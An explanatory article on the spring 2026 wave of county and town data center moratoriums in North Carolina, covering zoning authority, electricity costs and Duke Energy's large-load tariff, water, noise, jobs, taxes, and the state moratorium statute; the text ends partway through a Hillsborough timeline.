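# North Carolina county and town moratoriums on data centers, spring 2026

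## Data centers in North Carolina and who decides where they go

In spring 2026 a growing number of local governments in North Carolina paused or opposed large data centers, most of them proposed to meet demand from artificial intelligence (AI). The first pause dated from December 2025. Three counties adopted moratoriums, which are temporary legal halts on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, adopted its moratorium on April 20. Orange County, home of Chapel Hill, and Swain County, in the Great Smoky Mountains, followed on April 21. The town of Rural Hall, near Winston-Salem, passed and later reversed a resolution against a project. In Edgecombe County, on the eastern coastal plain, the dispute was over whether to sell county-owned land to a data center developer.

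The dataset *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026) lists 19 local measures against data centers or cryptocurrency mines as of April 2026. By June, dozens of local governments had passed moratoriums within six months, according to *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026), an article for the nonprofit news outlet Carolina Public Press.

### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus that houses networked computers, with the power and cooling they need. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the term to anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility. Large data centers hold racks of thousands of servers, which store files, stream video and run other companies' software. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs fans, chillers or water to carry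 the heat away. It usually also has backup generators for power cuts.

*Data centers in North Carolina* (2026), a page from the commercial project tracker Cleanview, defines a hyperscale data center as a campus for one of the largest cloud and AI companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that usually draws hundreds of megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts. *North Carolina Moratoria* quotes a comparison from Jason Walker, the planning director of Watauga County, who said a small data center of 1 to 10 MW uses as much power as 700 to 7,000 homes. Sound Rivers' *Edgecombe Co passes 2 year data center moratorium* describes a 300 MW data center that Energy Storage Solutions proposed for Edgecombe County in 2025. At Walker's ratio, it would use about as much power as 210,000 homes.

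Google's data center in Lenoir dates from 2007, and Apple's first one near the town of Maiden dates from 2009, according to UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina's data center boom is reshaping the state's energy environment*. AI has since increased the number and size of data centers in the state. Training a large AI model means running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and answering requests from millions of users takes many more. These chips draw far more power than ordinary servers and work best packed close together. *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina*, from the UNC School of Government, which trains the state's local officials, lists online streaming and cloud computing as causes alongside AI. Cleanview does not sort campuses into AI and non-AI because most new ones can serve both purposes. Speakers at public hearings who object to an "AI data center" are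 often guessing about the eventual tenant.

Counts of North Carolina's data centers vary with what they include. Thomae reported at least 93 in operation in June 2026, and more than 20 projects that companies had announced since the start of 2025. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratoriums Considered Around Raleigh-Durham* put the 2025 total at 110, which ranked the state twelfth in the country. Cleanview counted 21 in operation on November 14, 2026. Its count is lower because it counts whole buildings and pays less attention to small sites, whereas many directories count facilities, and a facility can be a single room that a company rents inside a larger building. Cleanview also counted 12 buildings under construction and 59 in planning, and these figures probably matter more for the politics of 2026. If developers finished all of them, which is far from certain, the number of operating buildings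 would more than quadruple.

### Who controls the land

Local governments mostly decide where data centers can go in North Carolina. A county's elected board of commissioners controls land use in unincorporated areas, which are outside any city or town. A town's elected board controls land within the town limits and may also regulate a belt just outside them, called its extraterritorial jurisdiction, which for a small town can reach about a mile. Beyond that, a town has little say. Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds* describes this problem in Clyde, a small town in Haywood County. Counties and towns also have planning boards of appointed residents, who review proposals and advise the elected board, but the elected board takes the final vote and may ignore their advice.

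In *Data Centers*, a set of slides on local powers nationwide, McElfish (2024) reduced the issue to two questions for a zoning ordinance: what kind of land use is a data center, and what process applies to it?

Suppose a developer wants to put a data center on a 300-acre hayfield two miles outside a small town. The field lies beyond the town's extraterritorial belt, so the county decides. If the county has zoned the field industrial and its ordinance lists data centers as a permitted use there, the developer may build by right. County staff check the plans against the written standards and issue the permit if they comply. The commissioners don't vote, and the neighbors may not learn of the project until work begins on the site.

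More likely, the map places a hayfield in an agricultural district. The developer then needs a rezoning, a change to the map that alters what an owner may build on that land. The planning board makes a recommendation, and the commissioners hold a public hearing and vote. After an ordinary rezoning to industrial use, the developer could drop the data center and build anything else the industrial district permits. Conditional zoning addresses this risk to the county by tying the rezoning to one project and to conditions that the owner and the county agree on, such as a noise limit or a wide strip of trees.

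The county could instead pass a text amendment, which changes the wording of the ordinance. Adding data centers to the uses allowed in the agricultural district would permit them on the hayfield and every other parcel in that district. A text amendment can also tighten the rules. WilmingtonBiz (2026) reported that Leland, a town near Wilmington with no data center proposals before it, added data centers to its ordinance in spring 2026, allowing them in only one district and requiring conditional zoning there. Town staff had noted that a developer's plans for about 120 acres of residential land in Matthews, outside Charlotte, collapsed under public pressure in fall 2025.

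In 2026, local ordinances commonly did not mention data centers. Staff must then decide which listed use comes closest, such as a warehouse or an office, and a generous reading can allow a huge project by right. Such gaps explain much of the appeal of a moratorium. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023) explained that state law lets local governments pause development approvals long enough to adopt new plans or rules. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Chapter 160D*, the state's land-use statute, those approvals include zoning permits, site plans, special use permits and building permits. Under a moratorium, the county in the hayfield example would stop taking the developer's applications for some months while it decided what its ordinance should require.

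The nearby town has weaker options. Its board could pass a resolution opposing the data center, but this would only state the town's position, and the commissioners could still approve the project. If the owner asked the town to annex the hayfield and the town agreed, the town board would take over the zoning decision, and the town could tax the buildings. If the county owned the field, the commissioners could decline to sell it, regardless of zoning.

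Some counties, especially in the mountains, do not zone all their land. They rely instead on narrower ordinances that set distances and buffers for disruptive industries wherever they locate. Those mountain counties were also the first to face a new, noisy kind of data center.

### The cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a data center whose computers run calculations around the clock to earn digital coins. In 2022, a large one in Cherokee County, in the far western corner of the state, drew national attention. Neighbors compared its constant low-frequency hum to "a jet that never leaves." They also complained about strain on the local power supply and falling property values, and felt that outside operators kept the profits while the community dealt with the problems, according to Smoky Mountain News' *A hard no to high-tech*.

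County moratoriums on cryptocurrency mining followed in 2023. *North Carolina Moratoria* dates Buncombe County's, which covered the unincorporated land around Asheville, to May 2 and Madison County's to June 13. On October 2, Cherokee County's commissioners imposed a one-year moratorium on "high-impact" facilities, including asphalt plants and cryptocurrency mines.

Buncombe County extended its pause in May 2024, for up to another year, while its planners drafted rules for cryptocurrency mines and, as a separate use, for data centers. Madison's pause ran out after 12 months, apparently with nothing to replace it. Cherokee's also expired. Commissioner Ben Adams asked the board to renew it and add AI data centers, but the board did not act. By then, a cryptocurrency mine at Marble, in the same county, had switched its computers to AI work, so a rule that named only cryptocurrency would not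 have covered its new use. Cleanview now ranks the Marble campus second in the state by operating capacity, behind Google's in Lenoir.

Some neighboring governments adopted more lasting rules. Henderson County paused mining for just 60 days in May 2023, then required permits, setbacks and noise limits. By June 2026 it was moving to apply the same restrictions to data centers, according to Hendersonville Lightning's *Local governments across state are pausing data centers* (2026). In November 2023, Haywood County tightened its high-impact ordinance, and the town of Waynesville banned mines and confined data centers to commercial and industrial districts. McDowell County banned new mines in January 2024.

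### The first data center moratoriums

Gates County, a rural county on the Virginia border, appears to have been the first in the new wave of moratoriums. Its staff had heard that developers were exploring the northeast of the state, though no project had been named yet. *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* stops data center applications in the county's unincorporated areas for one year and schedules four months of study, followed by drafting, public workshops and a final vote by month 12.

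Accounts differ on when the commissioners adopted the moratorium, with some giving June 2025 and others December. The text on the county's website leaves the dates blank. December is much more likely. *North Carolina Moratoria* gives December 17, 2025, citing the public radio station WUNC. That was the third Wednesday of the month, and an agenda from Gates County (2025) shows the board also meeting on the third Wednesday of October. In late February 2026, Axios (2026) placed the vote "in recent weeks," which loosely fits December but not June. If the vote was on December 17, the one-year moratorium ends in mid-December 2026.

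Clay County, next to Cherokee County, chose an indefinite ban instead of a temporary moratorium. On January 8, 2026, it prohibited commercial data centers, including any with a peak demand of 2 MW or more. The ban may not survive a legal challenge. *Pasquotank Commissioners adopt 12-month data center moratorium* (Layton, 2026) reports that when Pasquotank County commissioners considered a ban in November, their county manager warned that state law lets counties regulate the size, location and design of development but probably does not let them prohibit a whole category of it.

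At a January meeting in Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem, about 100 people stood outside the government center chanting "no data centers," according to WHQR's *North Carolina data center developers are moving hyperscale projects forward at hyperspeed* (2026).

Two moratoriums came on February 11, 2026. Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted one for 12 months to study impacts and standards before permitting any projects, according to its *Data Center Moratorium* page. Unlike Gates County, Chatham had a specific site in mind, an industrial park in Moncure, and the company behind a 750 MW project there soon sued.

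The other was in Canton, a mountain town that had lost its paper mill and more than 1,000 jobs. The mill's 185 acres had the heavy electrical equipment, gas lines, water and sewer capacity, and fast internet that data center developers look for. Tom Tomaka, a retired IBM employee who lives in the county, heard from a Duke Energy worker at a social event that someone was planning a data center for the site. Tomaka and a local organizer, Chelsea White-Hoglen, started a group chat. White-Hoglen and others then ran two teach-ins. On the night of the hearing, more than 100 people lined up outside a town hall with room for 49, and nearly four dozen spoke. Smoky Mountain News counted only two who really opposed the moratorium, one of them a union electrician who works at Facebook's data center in Forest City. The aldermen passed the moratorium unanimously.

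Canton had received inquiries from out-of-town companies, but WFAE's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026) found no concrete plans for the mill site and called the hearing more preventative than reactive. The next few places to act also had no concrete plans before them. Kings Mountain, west of Charlotte, voted 5–2 on February 24 for a 182-day pause. Developers had been calling, and the city's development ordinance, which dated only from 2021, did not define data centers. Brevard followed on March 16 and Boone on March 23, though neither had an active project to consider.

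## Electricity, water, noise, jobs and taxes: the claims and the evidence

Residents raised much the same objections at each hearing. When Charlotte's city council took public comment on May 26, 2026, most speakers wanted a moratorium. Their concerns included water, energy use, noise, light pollution and groundwater, according to slides from the City of Charlotte (2026). Speakers who opposed a moratorium called data centers critical infrastructure and said that some of the complaints applied to hyperscale sites but not smaller ones. The four projects in Charlotte's pipeline did vary widely in size, from 3 MW to as much as 500 MW.

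Any large data center needs a lot of electricity and employs few people for its size. Water use and noise depend much more on the cooling equipment the owner chooses. Local tax revenue depends on how much equipment the owner installs, how often the owner replaces it, and whether the county has agreed to refund some of the tax.

### How much electricity

Duke Energy supplies most of North Carolina's power through two utilities, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress. WFAE (2026) reported in February that Duke attributed about a third of the new demand it expected in the Carolinas to population growth and existing customers, and the rest to economic development. Duke expected data centers to drive 75% of the economic development share by 2030, or roughly half of all the new demand.

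The number of large customers seeking power from Duke has grown quickly. *Analyzing Duke Energy’s 2025/26 Proposed Carbon Plan*, from the North Carolina Sustainable Energy Association (NCSEA), counts eight advanced projects in Duke's spring 2023 forecast, with a combined peak of 1,350 MW. By late 2025 there were 38. In November 2026 Duke put its late-stage pipeline at 15,400 MW, almost unchanged since the first quarter, according to Penrod (2026) in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan*. That total includes factories and covers all of Duke's territory, including Florida and parts of the Midwest. Duke had signed agreements for about half of it. By comparison, Duke Energy Carolinas, the larger of Duke's two local utilities, owned 20,800 MW of generating capacity, according to Duke Energy (2025).

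Nobody knows how much of this demand will arrive. The North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force, which Governor Josh Stein created in August 2025, cited Duke forecasts of load growth from 16% to 60% over 15 years. Duke's 2026 plan uses a mid-range forecast, in which winter peak demand rises by more than 10 GW, or about 30%. To meet that growth, Duke proposes 18.5 GW of solar, 14 GW of gas, 13 GW of storage and about 4.5 GW of new nuclear, Utility Dive reported.

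A single campus can matter at this scale. Suppose a developer builds one of 900 MW, somewhat larger than the 750 MW project in Chatham County. Its yearly electricity use depends on its load factor, which is its average draw as a share of its maximum. Data centers run day and night, so their load factors are high, and 80% seems reasonable. Electricity Forum's *North Carolina Advocates Urge Utilities to Create Data-Center T&D Rates* describes a June 2026 design for special North Carolina rates that uses the same figure as a threshold. Duke's bill estimates assume a home uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, or 12 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.

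- Campus: 900 MW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours = 6,307,200 MWh a year
- Equivalent homes: 6,307,200 ÷ 12 = 525,600

North Carolina has a little over four million households, so this one campus would use as much electricity as about an eighth of them. The estimate falls to 394,200 homes at a 60% load factor and rises to 657,000 at 100%.

Published comparisons tend to be higher. The Watauga County planning director's ratio of 700 homes per megawatt gives 630,000 homes. WSOC TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates* (2026) equates 50 MW with the roughly 40,000 households of Concord, which would give 720,000. Both ratios hold only if the data center runs at full power all year or the homes use less electricity than Duke's example household. The difference doesn't change the basic picture, but it is a reason to ask for the load factor whenever someone quotes a number of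 homes.

Counting homes is also a poor way to gauge strain on the grid, because a utility builds to meet peak demand. During a cold spell in late January 2026, Duke expected a load of about 38,097 MW across both Carolinas, according to an emergency order from the US Department of Energy (2026). The 900 MW campus at full power would equal about 2.4% of that.

### Who pays for the power

Opponents say that households will pay for power plants built to serve data centers. Governor Stein made a similar argument in April 2026, while Duke Energy was asking for higher rates, saying that Duke was shifting costs from large industrial users "onto the backs of regular people" (Fortune, 2026). Duke's chief executive, Harry Sideris, replied that data center contracts require the companies to pay for their own infrastructure, and that rates were rising because of population growth and grid upgrades. Duke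 also projects billions of dollars in savings for existing customers, according to T&D World's *Duke Energy Says Data Center Growth Will Deliver Long-Term Customer Savings*.

Either side could be right, depending on how much it costs to serve the new customers. Duke is a regulated monopoly. The North Carolina Utilities Commission lets it recover its reasonable costs plus a return on its investment, and divides the total among classes of customers. In a simplified example, existing customers use 100 units of capacity at $10 each, for a total of $1,000, and a new data center needs another 10 units.

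If existing customers use 100 units of power at $10 each, their total bill is $1,000. If a data center then adds 10 units from new plants that cost $20 a unit, and the commission averages all the costs together, everyone pays $10.91 a unit. Existing customers pay 9% more, and the data center pays $109 for capacity that cost $200. If the system can instead serve the data center from spare capacity at no added cost, the price falls to $9.09. Opponents expect prices to rise as in the first case, while developers expect them to fall as in the second. Because Duke plans 14 GW of new gas plants, spare capacity seems unlikely to be enough for all the proposed data centers, though it may be enough for a small one that connects early.

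Regulators can avoid the problem with averaging costs (embedded cost allocation) by charging new customers for the costs they cause (incremental cost allocation). The Florida Office of Public Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, argued for attention to incremental costs in a case over Duke's Florida rates. Wires and substations that serve one campus are easy to charge to its owner, but it is harder to assign the costs of a power plant that feeds the whole grid and the fuel it burns.

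Duke also has to start building before a data center opens, and WSOC TV explained that the rules at the time did not guarantee that the data center would use the power it had requested, or be built at all. If the power went unused, other customers would pay for the unused plant. Business North Carolina's *NC regulators OK Duke Energy resource plan* reports that the commission recognized the risk of surplus capacity when it approved an earlier Duke plan.

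For months Duke insisted that it needed no special rules for data centers. Ouzts reported in *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina* that the company changed course in late June 2026 and proposed a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for very large users. Latitude Media criticized this first version as too weak. Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson also wanted something enforceable. Duke had signed a White House pledge not to shift data center costs onto families, and the North Carolina Department of Justice called on the company to make the same promise to the commission in writing. Duke had not yet proposed the tariff when Rowan, Orange and Swain Counties voted in April, so residents who worried about their bills were describing a real gap in the rules.

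The commission and the parties before it filled part of that gap over the next seven months. A July settlement took some large-load connection facilities out of Duke's rate base, the investment on which it earns a return. This helped shrink the rate base by $173.2 million, Port City Daily (2026) reported. The settlement also set up a separate proceeding on the large-load tariff. Will Scott counted this as a significant win in *The Duke Energy settlement is just the beginning*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund. In September the commission refused Duke permission for a gas turbine. *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that Duke had not established to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers.

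The main decisions came on November 16, 2026. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) sets out the terms for data centers above 50 MW:

- A data center above 100 MW must sign a contract of at least 15 years.
- It pays for at least 75% of the demand it contracted for, even if it uses less.
- It contributes to facilities built specifically for it and provides letters of credit for transmission upgrades.
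- It posts security against a "stranded-generation charge," which may fall due when the contract ends.

Under these terms, the 900 MW campus would pay for at least 675 MW of demand even if half its buildings were empty. The stranded-generation charge exists because a gas plant can run for decades, while most data center contracts last 10 to 15 years.

The commission has not decided some of the most expensive questions, including how to assign some transmission costs and how to calculate the stranded-generation charge. *Duke Energy’s N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase* (Rawe), a press release from the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, quotes critics who supported having a tariff but objected that it covers only a subset of large customers and leaves the fair-share question to a stakeholder process. In WSOC TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy’s rate increase on residential customers*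 (2026), Scott, who also spoke for the governor's task force, said that even if a data center pays for a gas plant, the new charge does not cover the fuel the plant burns. The orders also apply only to Duke. Dominion Energy serves part of the northeast, and electric cooperatives and town utilities set their own rates.

Duke estimates that the monthly bill for a Duke Energy Carolinas home using 1,000 kWh will rise by $6.53 in 2027 and another $4.66 in 2028. For Duke Energy Progress, the increases are $9.62 and $5.89. WSOC TV credits data centers with keeping the increase below what Duke first requested. That may be partly true, but the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from data centers and how much from the commission trimming other costs, or how much of the remaining increase data centers caused.

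The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, accepts that existing customers need protection from stranded costs. It disagrees with critics mostly about how much new regulation that protection requires.

### Water

Residents fear that a data center will drain a town's water supply. Developers usually answer that their closed-loop cooling system uses almost no water. Both can be right, because they are often talking about different types of cooling systems.

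In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building passes through a tower or over wet pads, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. The owner has to keep replacing the water that evaporates. In a fully sealed system, the same water circulates through pipes, and fans blow outside air over radiators to remove the heat.

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing one megawatt of heat for a day takes about 36,000 kilograms, or 9,500 gallons. A 55 MW data center that shed all its heat this way at full load would evaporate an estimated 520,000 gallons a day, compared with about 6.8 million for the 900 MW campus cooled the same way at an 80% load factor. Actual use could be lower, because many systems evaporate less in cool weather, or somewhat higher, because operators periodically flush out water that has grown too salty.

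By comparison, the company Flexential proposed a 55 MW data center in Salisbury, the seat of Rowan County, that it said would use less than 1,000 gallons of water a day, all for bathrooms and landscaping (City of Salisbury, *Responses to Questions from Community Meeting*, 2026). That is the developer's own figure, but it is believable for a sealed system with air-cooled equipment. The choice of cooling therefore changes the water use of a 55 MW building by a factor of 500 or more.

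Flexential's answer doesn't apply to every project. The company said that it could avoid water cooling because of its size, and that campuses drawing hundreds of megawatts often need it. The reason is probably cost and space more than physics. A large campus can install more radiators, but dry cooling uses more electricity on hot days and the equipment takes up a lot of land or roof.

The term "closed loop" can also mislead, because a building may circulate the water around its servers in sealed pipes but still consume a great deal of water by passing the heat to an evaporative tower outside. Salisbury's draft rules required closed-loop systems in general terms. A limit on gallons per day, or an outright ban on evaporative cooling, would be harder to get around. A state proposal, Senate Bill 730, includes such a ban, according to *Data Center report delivered to Edgecombe commissioners* (2026),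 by the environmental group Sound Rivers. The group objected that the bill would not restrict discharges of PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that some cooling systems use.

Even a data center with dry cooling uses water at the power plants that supply it. Nuclear, coal and most gas plants boil water to turn turbines and then have to cool the steam. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it sheds two units of heat for each unit of power, enough to evaporate up to about 800 gallons of water per MWh. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers needs closer to 200, and solar panels need almost none. At an 80% load factor, a 55 MW data center uses 1,056 MWh a day. Generating that much power would evaporate roughly 200,000 gallons if it all came from efficient gas plants, or up to about 800,000 if it all came from nuclear.

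Cooling design cannot eliminate the water used to generate a data center's electricity, although the mix of power plants can reduce it. Duke's plants draw on large lakes and rivers, often far from the data center, while an evaporative cooling tower usually uses the local utility's supply. For a town with a small reservoir, on-site water use is therefore the main concern.

### Noise

At a Stokes County meeting in February 2026, resident Kenny Smith asked how pleasant the meeting would be "with a vacuum cleaner running day and night," according to Business North Carolina's *Charlotte group's data center plan wins Stokes County rezoning* (2026). Developers tend to reply that they will meet a decibel limit. Salisbury's staff considered a limit at the level of a normal conversation, about 60 dBA, for property lines next to homes.

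Decibels (dB) measure sound on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound power, though most people hear it as about twice as loud. Doubling the power adds 3 dB, so the sound level from two identical fans is 3 dB higher than from one, and the level from ten is 10 dB higher. Sound from a single source in the open drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, which is why setbacks help.

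The "A" in dBA means that the meter gives less weight to pitches that people hear poorly, especially low ones. A limit of 60 dBA at the property line is reasonable next to a highway in the daytime. Salisbury's site adjoined Interstate 85, a railroad and other industry. The same limit can fail to protect people trying to sleep in the open country, where developers propose many of the largest projects and the background at night may be around 35 dBA. A steady 60 dBA there would have about 300 times the sound power of the background and seem five or six times as loud.

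Low-frequency hum is even harder to regulate. At 63 hertz, A-weighting subtracts about 26 dB, so a hum that measures 86 dB without the weighting registers as only 60 dBA and complies with a 60 dBA limit. Low sounds also pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones, so a neighbor may notice the hum most indoors. An ordinance can set separate limits for low frequencies or stricter limits for steady tones and for nighttime. To enforce them, the county needs better meters and someone trained to use them, and it has to separate the data center's sound from traffic and insects.

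Larger, slower fans, sound walls, enclosures and wide buffers can lower the noise level at a data center's boundary. Dry cooling saves water but can raise the noise level, because moving enough air takes many fans. A county that bans evaporative cooling without tightening its noise rules may reduce complaints about water but get more about noise.

The backup generators, usually diesel, also make noise, and local noise rules often exempt emergency equipment. Flexential said it tests its generators for fewer than 50 hours a year. Each would hold about 5,000 gallons of diesel, enough for roughly 24 hours. A generator that burns fuel at that rate produces around 3 MW, so a 55 MW site would need nearly 20 of them, and a 900 MW campus built the same way would need about 300. If the campus operator tested each one alone for 20 hours a year, at least one generator would be running for 6,000 of the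 year's 8,760 hours. Testing several at once would be louder but take fewer hours.

Backup generators also run outside tests. On January 26, 2026, the federal government authorized Duke to call on backup generators at data centers as a last resort in a grid emergency, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The department issued a similar order for hot weather in September. Such events are rare and short. The Stokes County project raised a bigger question because its developer planned to run on generators at first and connect to Duke's grid later. A careful ordinance would exclude plants that run every day from any exemption written for power cuts.

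### Jobs

Opponents say that data centers create very few permanent jobs, and developers' own estimates largely support this. Flexential estimated that a building of roughly 400,000 square feet in Salisbury would provide about 40 jobs. A data center on Canton's old mill site would pay taxes and use the existing electrical connections, but it would not replace the mill's roughly 1,000 jobs.

Investment per job was even higher in Wayne County, southeast of Raleigh. In June 2026 the commissioners approved incentives for a $756 million investment that came with a commitment to nine permanent jobs, or $84 million per job, according to Hoodline's *Wayne County Cuts $756 Million Mystery Deal For Just 9 Jobs* (2026). The county did not name the company or confirm that it was planning a data center, but many people suspected one because most of the spending was described as "high-value equipment."

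Construction employs far more people, but for a limited time. Flexential expected about 200 workers from more than 35 subcontractors. A large campus built in phases could keep crews busy for years, although specialist electricians and pipefitters often travel from project to project, and few of them may come from a rural county. After a data center opens, outside contractors get recurring work as companies replace equipment. Salisbury officials counted this work in the project's favor but did not quantify it.

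Better design won't raise the permanent total much. A data center needs technicians, guards and maintenance staff, and adding servers adds few people.

### Taxes

Tax revenue is the strongest local argument for a data center. In Stokes County, the developer, Drew Nations of Engineered Land Solutions, estimated that the project would pay $40 million a year in county property tax. At the time, the 1,845-acre site brought in less than $8,000. One commissioner who voted for the rezoning said the county desperately needed the money.

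At an illustrative tax rate of 60 cents per $100 of value, the estimated $40 million a year would require about $6.7 billion in taxable property. Most of that would have to be servers and electrical equipment, which North Carolina counties tax as business personal property.

Assessors generally value servers at what the owner paid minus depreciation each year, and computers lose most of their taxable value within about five years. At the same 60-cent rate, $1 billion of servers would yield $6 million a year at full value. If their assessed value fell to a fifth of the original cost, they would yield $1.2 million. Revenue recovers when the tenant buys new machines, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep doing so. But a county that bases its school budget on the first year's bill still risks a shortfall, because the tenant can move the servers, the most valuable part of the tax base,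 elsewhere.

Incentives can reduce tax revenue further. North Carolina local governments often collect the full property tax and then return part of it as a grant. In 2022 Salisbury agreed to return 90% of three years' real property tax on an industrial building that was never built. Flexential asked for no incentive, and the city said the company would pay all its property taxes. Until a county discloses any such agreement, residents cannot tell how much of the headline revenue it will keep.

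North Carolina also gives up state revenue by exempting qualifying data centers from sales tax on electricity and on equipment such as servers, cooling systems and generators. To qualify, a project generally needs at least $75 million in private investment within five years and must meet wage and health insurance standards. An older exemption for internet data centers requires $250 million and applies in less prosperous counties.

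At an assumed price of 7 cents per kWh, the 900 MW campus's electricity would cost about $441 million a year, and the usual 7% tax on that would be $31 million. On each $1 billion of servers, the state's 4.75% sales tax would be $47.5 million, with local sales tax on top. The state and local governments lose that sales tax again whenever the tenant replaces the machines. Supporters would answer that without the exemption the campus might go to another state, and North Carolina would collect nothing. That is plausible for some projects, since many states offer similar breaks, but it can't be true of every data center that claims the exemption. The governor's task force reportedly recommended a review, and state legislators have proposed repeal.

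The county hosting a data center keeps the property tax, but the whole state bears the cost of the state tax exemption, so a deal can help the county's budget while hurting North Carolina's.

Google's data center in Lenoir, in the foothills northwest of Charlotte, has the longest record to compare with these promises. In 2007 Google projected a $600 million investment and up to 210 jobs. Google has since put the workforce at around 250, including contractors, and Business North Carolina has reported a $600 million expansion. The company appears to have delivered roughly the investment and jobs it promised. In exchange, Lenoir and Caldwell County agreed to forgo all the property tax on Google's equipment and 80% of the tax on its land and buildings for 30 years. Since equipment makes up most of a data center's value, they gave up most of the kind of revenue that Stokes County's commissioners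 were hoping for.

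## What state law lets a local government pause

A county can need months to check a developer's figures on water, noise or taxes, and a by-right project can get its permits before the county finishes. A moratorium gives the county that time. *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, a section of North Carolina's land-use statute, authorizes these pauses and limits how long they may last and which projects they can stop.

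### What a moratorium may cover

Under subsection (a), a local government may pause "any development approval required by law." Elsewhere in the chapter, the General Assembly defines a development approval as a written administrative or quasi-judicial approval that a developer needs before starting work. Staff give administrative approvals, such as building permits, after checking plans against written standards. A board gives quasi-judicial approvals, such as special use permits, after hearing sworn evidence and deciding that the project meets the ordinance's standards.

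A rezoning fits neither description, because the commissioners vote on it as a change in the law. This matters little in practice, since they can always vote no, and some moratoriums also cover rezonings. Chowan County's moratorium bars staff from accepting any data center application, including one for rezoning (Layton 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*).

Local governments may not impose a moratorium in order to write new rules for residential uses, an exception that doesn't help data center developers. Lovelady reads it narrowly and thinks a town short of water or sewer capacity could probably still halt construction in general, including houses.

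The statute sets no maximum length for a moratorium. The duration must be reasonable for the conditions that prompted it, and can't exceed the time needed to resolve them. Charlotte chose 150 days, while the Raleigh suburb of Cary chose 18 months, according to WFAE. Both could be lawful, because the permitted length depends on how much work each government has to do.

### Notice, hearings and the four required statements

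The notice rules depend on the length of the pause. For a pause of 60 days or less, the board must hold one public hearing and publish a notice in a local newspaper at least seven days beforehand. For 61 days or more, it must follow the procedure for an ordinary zoning change and publish two notices in successive weeks, the first at least 10 days before the hearing. An extension also needs the longer procedure if it takes the total past 60 days. Henderson County's 60-day pause on cryptocurrency mining in 2023 was the longest the shorter procedure allows.

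The board can adopt a short pause without a hearing if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. A data center that nobody has started to build would rarely qualify as such a threat.

Publishing a notice also gives developers who see it a week or more to file an application before the vote, and filing in time can secure important rights.

Subsection (d) requires four statements in the ordinance itself:

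1. The problems that make the moratorium necessary, the alternatives the local government considered, and why it found them inadequate.
2. The approvals that the moratorium covers, and how pausing them will address the problems.
3. An end date, and why the moratorium needs to last that long.
4. The work that the local government will do during the pause, with a schedule.

The ordinance must contain all four when the board adopts it. A board that has already settled on a moratorium can easily neglect the alternatives. A county could often amend its existing ordinance immediately instead, or rely on the rules it already has, and it needs to explain why neither would be enough.

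### Exempt projects, vested rights and permit choice

Some projects can continue through a moratorium. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, subsection (c) exempts:

- a project with a valid building permit
- a project whose special use permit application the local government has accepted as complete
- development under an approved site-specific vesting plan, which is a detailed plan that protects the owner from rule changes for a set number of years
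- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums, relying in good faith on an earlier valid approval
- a subdivision plat, or map dividing land into lots, that the local government accepted for review before it called the hearing

Several of these exemptions reflect vested rights, which protect a landowner from rule changes made after a government has approved a project or the owner has substantially begun it. Suppose a company receives zoning and grading permits for a data center in January and spends $3 million preparing the site by May. If the county adopts a moratorium in June, the company has a strong claim to continue. A company that spent the same $3 million buying land, without any approval, has no such claim because it relied only on its expectation that the zoning would not change.

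If the rules change while a permit application is pending, permit choice lets the applicant choose the old version or the new one. During a moratorium the application normally waits, and permit choice applies "when permit processing resumes."

For example, a company submits a complete site plan on March 1. On April 1 the county begins a one-year moratorium, during which it adopts a 1,000-foot setback from homes. When the county starts processing applications again, the company can choose the rules that applied on March 1, so the moratorium delays its project by a year but the setback doesn't apply. Permit choice doesn't protect a developer who still needs a rezoning, because it covers only administrative and quasi-judicial permits.

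Local governments can exempt more than the statute requires. The City of Charlotte told developers that any project with a complete application before June 8, 2026, when its moratorium began, could go ahead. Rowan County exempted certain parcels from its moratorium.

### Extensions and court review

Subsection (e) makes a moratorium hard to extend. The local government must have taken all the "reasonable and feasible steps" it proposed in the original ordinance, and new facts and conditions must justify the extra time. A board that ignores its announced schedule will struggle to meet these conditions. The extension must also include the four statements again and identify the new facts.

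Subsection (f) lets anyone aggrieved by a moratorium ask a court to block it, and requires the courts to give the case priority. Without that priority, a one-year moratorium could easily expire before a judge ruled on it.

The local government has the burden of showing that it followed the required procedure. The statute refers to the procedural requirements of "this subsection," but that subsection covers lawsuits and contains no procedural requirements for a local government. Lovelady reads the burden as covering the statutory requirements for moratoriums, which makes more sense. A developer that claims an exemption probably still has to prove the facts behind it, such as how much it spent and which approval it relied on.

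### Hillsborough's pause, step by step

Hillsborough, the seat of Orange County, adopted a short pause and then extended it. The Town of Hillsborough's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratoria on Development Approvals for Data Centers* (2026) gives the dates:

- **May 11, 2026:** The town board passed a resolution announcing that it would consider a moratorium.
- **May 27:** The board held a hearing and adopted a 60-day pause.
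- **May 28:** The pause began, with an end date of July 27.
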